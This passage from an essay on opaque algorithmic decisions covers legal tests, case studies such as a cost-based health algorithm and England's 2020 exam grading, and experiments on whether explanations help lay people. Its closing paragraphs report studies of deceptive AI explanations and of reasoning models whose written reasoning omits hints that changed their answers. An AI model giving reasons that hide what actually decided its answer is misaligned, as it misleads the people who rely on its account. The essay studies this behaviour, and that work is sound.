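Other lawyers disagree about whether courts need a new test. A review on the law site Jotwell notes that the lack of a causal explanation had no place in existing discrimination doctrine. Selmi (2022) argues that existing law is adequate even for black boxes, and that algorithms are likely to discriminate less than people do.

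### A cause that nobody has found

Selbst and Barocas reply that a model may have found something legitimate that nobody has identified. Musical taste might predict performance because both depend on some unknown trait that has nothing to do with race or species. They say that Grimmelmann and Westreich treat the ability to tell a story about a decision as a sign that it is legitimate, because they presume that an unexplained model has detected membership of a protected group.

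This is partly unfair. Grimmelmann and Westreich allow the employer to defend its model by identifying a hidden, innocent cause, and in the song example they describe empirical evidence that fast music leads officers to exercise more. A plausible story would not be enough. The real disagreement is about causes that exist but nobody can demonstrate. In those cases, Grimmelmann and Westreich would let the employer lose, because someone has to bear the consequences of not knowing and the employer introduced the model.

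Pauline Kim's example shows why a story alone would be too easy a test. The recruitment software firm Cornerstone OnDemand studied about 50,000 people who had taken its online job assessment and then been hired, mostly in customer service and sales. Government Executive's *People Who Use Firefox or Chrome Are Better Employees* (2015) reports that those who took the test in a browser they had chosen, such as Firefox or Chrome, performed better and stayed in their jobs about 15 per cent longer than those who used Safari or Internet Explorer. Kim thought that some unobserved trait might explain this, or that it might be a coincidence. The firm's chief analytics officer guessed that people who install Firefox are informed consumers who make active choices. That may be true, but an employer could defend nearly any feature if such guesses were enough.

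Even without a story to explain the model, a court could learn something by comparing scores with performance within each group. In the table, Amy and Charles receive the same score although Charles performs far better, and the same is true of Bert and Denise. We would expect this if the model had detected only diet. If, across many officers, higher-scoring herbivores did better than lower-scoring ones, the model would have to be measuring something else as well, even if nobody could say what. That would rule out the worst case, in which the model detects only diet, but it would not clear the model completely, because a score can combine real ability with species.

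Such comparisons are easier with algorithms than with people. Yunsieg Kim and Jacob Eisler point out in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026) that an algorithm's outputs are reproducible and its biases can be measured under controlled conditions, whereas it is nearly impossible to isolate the source of a disparity in a human gatekeeper's "holistic judgment". Kleinberg and co-authors similarly argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect, despite their opacity, if the law imposes the right requirements.

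### What to do with strange rules

Selbst and Barocas find two default rules in these debates. On their reading, the computer scientists who studied the pneumonia and snow examples would remove relationships that are clearly wrong and keep the strange ones. The lawyers would keep relationships that clearly make sense and discard the strange ones unless the employer could justify them.

Keeping strange rules by default will sometimes preserve a harmful one, and discarding them by default will sometimes lose a sound one. Let q be the probability that a strange rule is harmful, H the harm a harmful rule does if kept, and B the benefit lost if a sound rule is discarded. The expected loss is qH from keeping the rule and (1 − q)B from discarding it. Suppose q is 0.1 and B is 1. If H is 50, as might be true when a hospital decides which patients to send home, the expected loss is 5 from keeping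 the rule and 0.9 from discarding it. If H is 1, as might be true when a shop decides which shoes to advertise, the expected loss from keeping the rule is only 0.1, and the loss from discarding it is still 0.9.

Nobody knows q. By definition, intuition gives no expectation about a nonintuitive rule, so q has to be estimated from evidence, such as how often nonintuitive rules have failed in similar settings.

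The two mistakes also harm different people. Keeping a harmful rule hurts the rejected applicants, who are badly placed to discover the harm. Dropping a sound rule makes the employer's decisions less accurate and hurts the applicants whom the rule would have favoured. This difference supports the lawyers' default where a protected group is already losing out, the only cases to which Grimmelmann and Westreich apply it, but gives much less support to a general ban.

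The pneumonia researchers rejected the neural networks because they could not see what rules the networks contained, and they wanted to investigate the terms for lung disease and chest pain before deciding whether to remove them. Selbst and Barocas also want more investigation, and they want developers to document how they built a model. A default for handling strange rules is needed only when an investigation finds nothing or nobody has time for one.

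A false rule that looks sensible passes under the computer scientists' default because it is not clearly wrong, and under the lawyers' default because it seems clearly right.

### Why causal rules may still be strange

Many critics hope to avoid these problems by allowing only rules based on causes. Selbst and Barocas see the appeal, since a bank that knows the mechanism connecting a feature to repayment can always explain why the rule holds. But the explanation may be one that nobody would have guessed or that nobody finds acceptable.

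Evidence can show that one thing causes another without showing how. Suppose a bank sends its borrowers payment reminders on blue or white paper, chosen at random, and those who receive blue paper repay more often. With enough borrowers, this would be good evidence that the colour makes a difference, but the bank might have no idea why. A law that required causal evidence would accept the use of blue paper, but one that required an intuitive connection might not.

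The asthma rule shows that a causal connection can be real and still mislead. Asthma lowered the death rate among those patients because it led doctors to put them in intensive care. A developer who asked only whether the relationship was causal could have answered yes and kept the rule. The narrower, useful question was what would happen to a patient with asthma if the hospital sent them home.

Causal explanations do not settle questions of value either. Suppose an employer shows that long commutes cause people to leave their jobs, and therefore rejects applicants who live far away. The mechanism is familiar and the prediction may be accurate. But suppose also that the distant neighbourhoods are mostly home to one ethnic group because landlords elsewhere once refused to rent to its members. People can accept every step of the causal explanation and still think the employer should not use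 the rule.

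## Decisions that look sensible and do harm, and decisions that look strange and do not

The employer who rejects distant commuters is invented, but several real systems have rested on ideas that seemed just as reasonable and did harm. At least one other system has done well in tests although nobody could say how it worked. A decision can look sensible or strange, and it can be harmful or sound. Each of the four combinations has at least one documented example, though some examples are much better than others.

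### Health spending in place of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

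The algorithm uses one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict what the patient's care will cost the next year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, their own doctor considered whether to enrol them.

Few people would object to this if they heard it described, because sick people need more care, care costs money, and the programme exists partly to reduce spending. Experts also found it sensible. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

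Obermeyer and colleagues had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. They asked whether patients with the same score were equally ill. If H is a patient's health and R is the score, an unbiased algorithm would satisfy

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

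Yet the algorithm predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the two groups' costs were similarly close at other scores. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them.

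The researchers then trained three new models on the same hospital's data that differed only in what they predicted. "Avoidable cost" here means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the model predicted | Black share of top-scoring patients | Top scorers' share of all costs | Top scorers' share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
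| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Any of the three targets would sound reasonable, but the choice between them nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those ranked highest. The model that predicted illness was worse at finding expensive patients, so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money might still prefer the first model, though it could no longer say that the model selected the sickest people.

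The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to change the prediction target to a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The new target was much fairer, although it sounds no more sensible than the old one.

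Doctors had a chance to correct the original scores, because they decided about most of the patients the hospital considered. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9 per cent. Other factors, such as where patients lived, also affected enrolment, so this is not a clean test of the doctors' judgement. The result is still discouraging for anyone who expects professionals to catch this kind of error by judging individual cases.

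An explanation would not have helped the patient much either. If the hospital had told a Black woman that it left her out because her expected costs were too low, the explanation would have been accurate, and she might well have found it reasonable. The error became visible only when somebody compared thousands of patients using a measure of health that the algorithm did not predict.

Researchers still use the case to test ways of finding such errors sooner. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that the AEquity method could identify the least biased of the three targets from a small sample, starting with 1,024 patients, or 3 per cent of the available data. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026), however, argues that a conventional check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity.

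### Exam grades and a school's past results

In March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer's exams because of the pandemic. In England these included A levels, which determine most university places. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and ranked their pupils in every subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, describes what happened next in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). For each subject at each school, a statistical model predicted the spread of grades from the school's earlier results, and adjusted it if the new pupils had done better or worse in previous exams than their predecessors. The teachers' rankings then determined which pupils received which grades.

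Suppose the model predicted two A grades for a class of 25. The pupils ranked first and second would get them, and the third would get a B at best, even if her teacher was sure she deserved an A.

Ofqual had good reasons to adjust the teachers' grades. Without adjustment, the proportion of A levels at the top grade, A*, would have risen from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in one year. Some schools had also been more generous than others, which was unfair to pupils at the stricter ones. Ofqual compared several models and chose the one that predicted grades most accurately without systematically affecting protected groups. Its criteria also included how easily schools could understand the method.

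In tests on the previous year's results, the model placed more than 90 per cent of pupils within one grade of their true result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. That looked reassuring, but a difference of one grade can determine whether a pupil gets into university.

When the results came out, nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. The Independent's *'Worst-case scenario'* reports that pupils protested, and that within days the government let them keep the teacher's grade wherever it was higher. BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support* reports that Ofqual's chair told MPs the basic mistake was to think the public would ever accept the system. In a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *A-Level row*, he also wrote that the system had failed to win confidence even where it worked exactly as intended.

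The harm is harder to establish here than in the hospital case. The Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed the grading models of all four UK nations in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021). It reports that the regulators' analyses found no widening of the gap between rich and poor pupils, though many people believed the model had caused one. An Ofqual paper, *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group*, found that the changes to teachers' grades were similar in size across social groups, although better-off pupils lost more at A and A* and poorer pupils lost more at lower grades.

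Pupils also had a complaint that these averages do not resolve. The model limited what a pupil could achieve based on earlier pupils' results at the same school, however hard the pupil worked. Huang and Grote cite this case, along with the hospital algorithm, as an example of a convenient measure that did not match what it was supposed to represent. So the public was probably wrong about inequality between groups, but had good reason to object to how the model treated individuals. People's reactions to a decision can mix factual and moral judgements, and one can be wrong while the other is right.

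Class size created another unfairness. No statistical model can reliably predict grades for a handful of pupils, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had fewer than about 15 pupils in a subject. This was statistically sensible, but teachers' grades tended to be generous, so a pupil taking Latin in a class of six could get a better result than an equally able pupil taking biology in a class of forty.

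Going back to teachers' grades raised average grades most at schools and colleges with weaker past results, according to *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*. This is probably because their pupils had more room to move up, so we cannot tell from the rise how many of them the model had graded unfairly.

### A fraud score and a hospital alarm

A fraud score with an equally plausible rationale contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to estimate which childcare benefit applications were likely to be wrong, and its staff examined those that scored highest. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Officials could see an obvious reason to include it, because foreign parents qualified only if they had the right to live in the country. But the Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that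 using nationality in the model was unnecessary and discriminatory.

A parliamentary committee reported in the same year that many of the parents whom officials suspected of fraud had made small mistakes or none, yet still had to repay large sums. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The score caused only part of the harm. It influenced whom officials investigated, but much of the damage came later, from rules that let the authority reclaim a whole year's benefit over a minor error.

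Some systems do harm by making too many mistakes, a problem nobody can see by looking at one decision. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes a sepsis alarm that hundreds of American hospitals were using before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Any single alert might seem reasonable, since a patient ill enough to be in hospital usually has some sign that could point to sepsis. The review notes that doctors cannot judge the alarm's overall performance from the alerts because they see them one patient at a time.

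### Removing race or sex from the data

The most intuitive way to stop a model from discriminating is to leave people's race or sex out of its inputs. This prevents it from treating two otherwise identical applicants differently because of their sex, but it can also make the model's mistakes fall more heavily on one group.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 70 per cent. It has 1,000 male and 300 female applicants, and all it knows about them is whether they have a gap in their employment. Of those without a gap, 90 per cent of both sexes would repay. Men with a gap have mostly lost a job, while women with a gap have mostly been looking after children and gone back to steady work:

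| Applicants with a gap | Number | Would repay | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Women | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Together | 300 | 180 | 60% |

If the bank deletes sex from its data, it sees only the bottom row and refuses everyone with a gap. It refuses 100 of the 820 men who would have repaid, or 12 per cent, and 80 of the 260 women who would have repaid, or 31 per cent. If it had kept sex in the data, it would have approved the women with a gap and refused none of the women who would have repaid. It would have lent to 20 more women who default, but its total mistakes would still have fallen from 280 to 220.

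This does not mean the bank should consider applicants' sex when it decides on loans. Credit laws often forbid that, and it would put men with a gap at a disadvantage because of what other men do. The bank could ask applicants why they stopped working. That question would separate the two kinds of gap directly, and it would also help men who stayed at home with their children. Because deleting sex from the data looks like a complete solution, people are less likely to think of asking.

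Something similar happens with scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel reported in 2018 that in Broward County, Florida, women reoffended less often than men with the same score on COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. A score that does not allow for this difference overstates women's risk of reoffending, and a judge who relies on it may detain women who could safely have gone home.

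The hospital algorithm shows a different limit of deleting attributes such as race. It never used race, and neither did any of the three models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained, yet the Black share of top-scoring patients ranged from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent across those models. Adding race would probably have done little to help the original algorithm. Black and White patients with equal scores already had nearly equal costs, so including race would have raised the cost forecasts for Black patients by only about 3 or 4 per cent. The algorithm would still have been predicting costs instead of health needs.

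### Pain that doctors could not see on an X-ray

The best example of an opaque model that seems to have reduced an injustice concerns knee arthritis. Pierson and colleagues (2021) built the model specifically to remedy a health disparity, according to *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, which uses it as a case study.

Black Americans with arthritic knees report more pain than White patients, even when their X-rays get the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the standard measure doctors use to judge how severe the disease is. One explanation is that something outside the knee, such as stress, makes their pain worse. Another is that the scale misses damage inside the knee. Which explanation is right matters for treatment, because surgery can help only with damage inside the knee.

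To find out which was right, the researchers trained a neural network to predict pain directly from X-rays, using 25,049 images from 2,877 patients and those patients' own pain scores. They then tested it on 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. The gap fell to 9.7 points when the researchers compared people with the same standard grade, and to 6.1 when they compared people with the same network prediction. The standard grade therefore accounted for 9 per cent of the gap and the network's prediction for 43 per cent.

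The researchers could not say what the network had detected, so it is more opaque than a rule such as the one about pears, which anyone can read. A doctor judging it by intuition would have little to go on except a general feeling that pain doesn't show on an X-ray, or that radiologists would have noticed if it did. The standard grade seems sensible and has been used for decades, but doctors developed it by studying White British patients.

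Nobody could inspect the network's reasoning, so the evidence for it comes from tests. It predicted pain better than the standard grade even among Black patients alone, which suggests that it had not merely learned to recognise race from the images and predict more pain for Black patients. When the team retrained it on data that contained no Black patients, it accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the standard grade. Versions trained on equally large but diverse samples accounted for 4.9 times as much on average. Leaving a group out of the training data therefore did harm, even though the network received only X-rays and was never given a patient's race.

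These results do not yet show that patients would be better off. The network's prediction explains only 16 per cent of the variation in pain between individuals, and the standard grade only 10 per cent. If surgeons had used the network's prediction to decide who had severe disease, the proportion of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery would have risen from 11 to 22 per cent, but the study did not show that the extra operations would have relieved pain.

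There is also a more specific reason for caution, which is that a network might predict pain by recognising the clinic that took the X-ray, if patients at one clinic report more pain. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which recruited patients at several American clinics. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024) reports that a network could identify which clinic had taken an X-ray in this collection more than 95 per cent of the time. The knee researchers looked for a pattern that worked at only one site and found none. They also said that others should test the network on new groups of patients, and the description "sound" is provisional until someone does.

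### How often each combination occurs

The remaining combination, a rule that looks strange and does harm, is the hardest to find examples of. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* discusses a model that predicted strokes partly from sinusitis, accidental injury and screening for colon cancer, none of which has much to do with strokes. People who have these on record tend to see doctors often, so the model is likely to work worse for patients who rarely do. But the checklist describes a risk of unequal treatment and mentions no patient who came to harm. The asthma rule would have been dangerous too, but the researchers caught it before any hospital used it.

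| | Harmful | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks sensible** | Choosing patients by expected spending; grading pupils by their school's past results | Choosing patients by a mixture of expected illness and spending |
| **Looks strange or is opaque** | Predicting strokes from sinusitis (a likely harm) | Predicting knee pain from X-rays by an unknown route (in tests so far) |

Where a case belongs in the table can depend on who is judging it. The grading model seemed sensible to the statisticians who chose it and outrageous to many of the pupils who received its grades. The hospital algorithm now seems obviously flawed to anyone who has read about it, but an entire industry had considered it reasonable.

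One good example in the top left is enough to prove that a decision can look sensible and still do harm, and one in the bottom right proves that a decision can look strange and be harmless. But the examples cannot prove that appearance and quality are unrelated. For that to be true, sensible-looking rules would have to be harmful as often as strange-looking ones, and a few examples can't establish how often either kind does harm.

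In a hypothetical set of 1,000 rules, 900 look sensible and 100 look strange, and 45 of the sensible ones and 30 of the strange ones are harmful. All four combinations occur, as in the table, but a strange rule is six times as likely to be harmful as a sensible one (30 per cent against 5), so strangeness would be a very useful warning. An inspector who examined only the strange rules would still miss 45 of the 75 harmful ones, because sensible rules are so much more common.

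Real numbers of this kind would have to come from a broad sample of systems in use. One group of people would rate how sensible each rule looked without knowing its effects, and another would measure the effects without knowing the ratings. Published cases are a poor substitute because obviously absurd harmful rules rarely reach a hospital, and researchers have more reason to write about surprising results. Both tendencies would make plausible but harmful rules look more common, relative to strange and harmful ones, than they are among all the rules developers consider.

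## Whether explanations help ordinary people tell good decisions from bad

Many arguments for explaining automated decisions assume that explanations help people spot bad ones. Researchers have tested this many times, mostly by showing lay people a model's answers with or without explanations and comparing what they do. In most experiments, explanations changed how people felt about a decision more than they improved their judgement of it. The main exceptions are tasks in which people could use the explanation to check the answer themselves.

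### The feeling of understanding

People tend to think they understand how things work better than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their procedure, as *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes it, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked. They answered a question that required real knowledge of each mechanism, read an expert's account and rated themselves again, this time lower. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so the result was not just general overconfidence.

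A credit model is also a mechanism, and Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether explaining one produces the same illusion. They asked 107 people online to imagine that they were private lenders on a lending website. The participants saw 16 loan requests and a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. The model combined the votes of 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each borrower. Participants first studied the estimates alone. Then they saw the same kind of table with coloured shading, based on Shapley values, that showed how far each fact had moved the estimate up or down from the average of 32 per cent. Having three or more dependants, for example, lowered one borrower's estimated risk by 7 percentage points. The participants rated their understanding of the model five times:

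| Stage | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| After studying the estimates alone | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 4.61 |
| After taking a test on what it would predict | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

On average, the online participants got 2.66 of the eight test questions right, when guessing would have produced 1.86. Writing and taking the test barely changed their confidence ratings. Most people lowered theirs only when they saw their mistakes, and the group ended up less confident than before it saw any explanation. In a second group of 40 people, whom a researcher supervised by video, writing lowered the average rating from 4.60 to 3.95. Those participants also spent much longer on the task. A refused loan applicant has no test results to show her what she misunderstood, so she might remain as confident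 as the online group was after the explanations.

The experiment does not show whether the shading taught people anything. Chromik and colleagues did not test participants before showing them the explanations, and someone who knew only that missed payments are a bad sign might have scored above chance without them.

People overestimate their understanding of human decisions even more than their understanding of algorithmic ones. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked 400 people how well they understood the way a judge or an algorithm estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. People who answered straight away rated their understanding of the judge at 5.35 out of 7 and of the algorithm at 3.96. People who first had to explain the process in detail gave ratings of 3.22 and 3.03, so most of the difference disappeared. The researchers found the same pattern for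 recruiters and radiologists.

Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make the decision and assume that the judge reasons similarly. In another experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to predict reoffending and told others that it is very difficult. Participants who were told it was easy overestimated their understanding of the judge by 1.38 points, compared with 0.48 for the others. The message did not significantly change how much they overestimated their understanding of the algorithm. A loan applicant may similarly think she understands a model when its explanation resembles her own reasoning, although these experiments did not test that.

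Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024) found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that merely believing an explanation was available gave people a false sense of understanding, apparently because it made them feel empowered. That false sense could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A bank that offers explanations on request might therefore gain the trust of customers who never ask for one.

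Chatbots may strengthen the illusion. *Overconfidence without Understanding* reports an experiment in which 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote their explanations. One group put the questions to a version of ChatGPT that returned texts the researchers had prepared, another read the same texts directly, and a control group got nothing. The chatbot users' later ratings of their own explanations fell furthest below their predictions. Their explanations were also less accurate than those of the students who read the texts directly. The experiment was small, but both groups saw the same texts, so the wording cannot explain the difference.

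Nguyen's *The seductions of clarity* argues that a false sense of understanding can make people stop investigating too soon. Nobody has time to investigate every question fully, and Nguyen suggests that people often use their feelings to decide when they have thought enough, continuing while they are confused and stopping when things feel clear. This habit is sensible, but anyone who can make an account feel clear can exploit it. Genuine understanding makes it easier to sort things into categories, connect them and explain them to others. A conspiracy theory can make all of this feel even easier, because its inventor doesn't have to fit the facts. Nguyen thinks official scores can have a similar effect without anyone intending it, for instance when an index reduces a country's quality of life to one number.

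The philosopher J. D. Trout recommends ignoring the feeling and asking whether an explanation leads to good predictions. Nguyen replies that this may suit scientists working over many years but not people who have to decide today. With automated decisions, a regulator may be able to follow Trout's advice, but a loan applicant usually can't, because she sees only one prediction.

Nguyen offers the account as a plausible hypothesis that would explain several other findings, not as something experiments have established. It fits one result from the lending study, in which online participants could explore the explanations for up to ten minutes but stopped after 3.8 minutes on average, when they still understood little. But they were paid a fixed fee, which also gave them a reason to hurry.

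### Judging fairness from the words a model uses

An explanation might still help people notice that a model is unfair, even if they don't understand the model well. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022; final version 2024). They asked 600 lay people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI system recommended an answer each time, and participants earned five pence for every correct decision. The system was right about eight of the people and wrong about six. All six mistakes followed gender stereotypes, with three female professors classified as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

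Some participants saw only the recommendations. Others also saw the words that had most influenced the system. For one group, these words came from a model trained on job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". For another, they came from a model trained on words that indicate gender, such as "husband" and, less obviously, "dance". The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so everybody received the same recommendations.

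| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Average fairness rating (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be chance, and a participant who accepted every recommendation would have got 57 per cent right. But the highlighted words greatly affected how fair the system seemed. Participants who rated it least fair rejected 52 per cent of its recommendations, while those who rated it most fair rejected 31 per cent. The more suspicious participants rejected more of both the bad and the good recommendations, in about the same proportion as everyone else.

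The explanations also changed who was affected by the mistakes. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3 per cent of women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9 per cent of men professors. The gap shrank from about 19 percentage points to 9.7 among participants whose explanations showed gendered words, because they were more willing to label women as professors and men as teachers, whether or not the label was correct. Job-related words widened the gap because participants followed more of the stereotyped recommendations. The gendered words made the system look worse and led to mistakes being spread more fairly, but they didn't reduce the number of mistakes.

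The low fairness ratings may have been justified. Participants rated the system's procedures, including whether it was fair to consider the highlighted words. Someone can reasonably object to guessing a person's job from the word "husband" even if another method would give the same answer. But participants could not use this objection to identify which recommendations were mistaken. The researchers also deliberately made the task hard by leaving out the easiest biographies and including no mistakes that went against stereotypes.

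An earlier experiment found that explanations could reveal unfairness, but that their effect partly depended on the values people already held. In *Explaining Models* (2019), participants judged predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. One explanation was that the model would have rated a defendant called Nolan as unlikely to reoffend if he had been white. This lowered the fairness ratings given by participants who already thought it unfair to use race, but not those given by others. Explanations of individual cases exposed such problems better than general descriptions of the model, which increased confidence among people who already trusted machine learning.

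Explanations are less useful when the important fact does not look important. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared loan models that used gender directly with models that used a proxy, meaning something correlated with gender. Explanations helped participants notice bias in the models that used gender, but not in those that used a proxy. Telling participants about the correlation helped them recognise the unfairness and make fairer decisions. The hospital algorithm in the previous section had the same problem, because "expected cost" does not sound biased against Black patients unless someone explains the connection.

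Schoeffer and colleagues cite research by Julian Nyarko and co-authors (2021), who found that people's attitudes to using features such as race could change once they learned that leaving them out can harm disadvantaged groups. A list of the features a model used doesn't show these effects, so someone who sees only the list may reach a firm verdict that she would revise if she knew the effect of leaving a feature out.

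### Explanations that people could check

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of experiments on AI advice, found that explanations rarely helped people and AI together make better decisions than either made alone. The explanations often made people more confident or made the AI seem more useful without improving decisions. The review argues that explanations help when they let people check the AI's answer.

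In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five studies in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze themselves. Anyone can trace a suggested route and see whether it runs into a wall, but people can't use a list of highlighted words to check in the same way whether someone is a professor.

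Examples may also be more useful than lists of features. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) asked people to think aloud while they used AI predictions explained by either features or similar past cases. The feature-based explanations increased participants' reliance on wrong predictions and did not improve their decisions. The past cases led to better decisions, partly because participants could use their own intuitions about the task to notice when a prediction was doubtful.

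Explanations can make people's decisions more accurate without improving their judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues mention a 2019 experiment in which explanations made people much better at recognising deceptive texts. They point out that accuracy can rise because an explanation persuades people to follow a good model more often. If the model were bad, the same explanation would make their decisions less accurate. To tell persuasion from better judgement, researchers have to count how often people reject the model's correct answers as well as how often they reject its mistakes.

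How much an explanation helps depends on the task as well as the type of explanation. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested feature attributions with 1,150 participants in three realistic situations, and found that the same methods helped much more in some situations than in others. A method that works in one experiment may therefore do little for someone who has been refused a loan.

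In most respects, a loan refusal is more like the biographies than the maze. The applicant cannot use an explanation to verify that she would have defaulted, because she never got the loan. But she can check the facts about herself that went into the decision. If the explanation lists her income as £3,000 when she earns £30,000, she will notice at once and can prove the mistake. On this evidence, a lay person is better placed to find errors in her own record than in the model's rule.

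### Explanations that hide the real reasons

In 2020 Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed that a misleading explanation can win people's trust in a biased model by leaving out the source of the bias. Their model used race and gender to make bail decisions, and they produced explanations that closely matched its decisions without mentioning either. People who knew about bail decisions were much more willing to trust the model after seeing these explanations than after seeing ones that included race and gender.

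A misleading explanation can match a model's decisions very closely. Suppose a bank's model refuses every applicant from one ethnic group, who make up 20 per cent of applicants, and accepts everybody else. Suppose also that 95 per cent of the group's applicants, and no other applicants, live in one postcode area. The explanation "the model refuses people from this area" then matches 99 per cent of decisions, failing only for the 1 per cent of applicants who belong to the group but live elsewhere. An auditor who measured only this match would rate the explanation highly. A customer who heard it might think the rule harsh, but she would not know that the model refuses people because of their ethnicity.

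Explanations can build trust even when they contain no information about how a system works. In a 2019 experiment by Malin Eiband and co-authors, cited by Schoeffer and colleagues, such "placebic" explanations could produce levels of trust similar to those produced by real ones. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues that such influence is manipulative when the person using it is indifferent to whether it reveals good reasons to the audience. On that view, a bank could manipulate its customers without lying, by choosing whichever accurate explanation produced the fewest complaints.

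Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that the law should not require the explanations that most current methods produce. They call these methods "insincere-by-design" because the methods explain an opaque model's output only afterwards. Several explanations may fit the same decision, they argue, so a person can't rely on any one of them when planning what to do next. An explanation may also leave out what actually produced the result, giving her no basis for blaming anyone. Babic and Cohen note that Canada's Bill C-27 of 2022 would have required firms to disclose "the reasons or principal factors" behind a prediction, which an explanation constructed afterwards may not include.

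Babic and Cohen's objection that explanations may not give a model's actual reasons is strongest against methods that build a simplified copy of the model. It is weaker against counterfactual explanations, which a bank can find by rerunning the model itself. Like Rudin, Babic and Cohen would rather use readable models, and they would openly accept any loss of accuracy. Readable models would remove the deception but would not necessarily make people better judges. Schoeffer and colleagues used simple models of this kind to ensure that their explanations were faithful, and participants still could not tell good recommendations from bad ones.

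Language models create a new form of this problem because they can write fluent reasons for almost any answer. In an experiment that Valdemar Danry and colleagues published in 2025, 589 people judged whether statements such as news headlines were true, with advice from an AI system. The system's false verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with deceptive explanations. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, but they were less persuasive when the argument was logically invalid. People can notice an invalid argument without knowing the subject, so here too they did better because they had something to check.

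A language model's stated reasons can also be wrong without anyone having told it to deceive. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested two models that write out their reasoning before answering, using questions that contained a hint to the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's reasoning 39 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both, and their rates may differ. But the experiment shows that detailed reasoning can leave out something that decided the answer. A welfare officer who asked a chatbot why it had recommended refusing a claim would need other evidence to know whether the reply gave the actual reasons.

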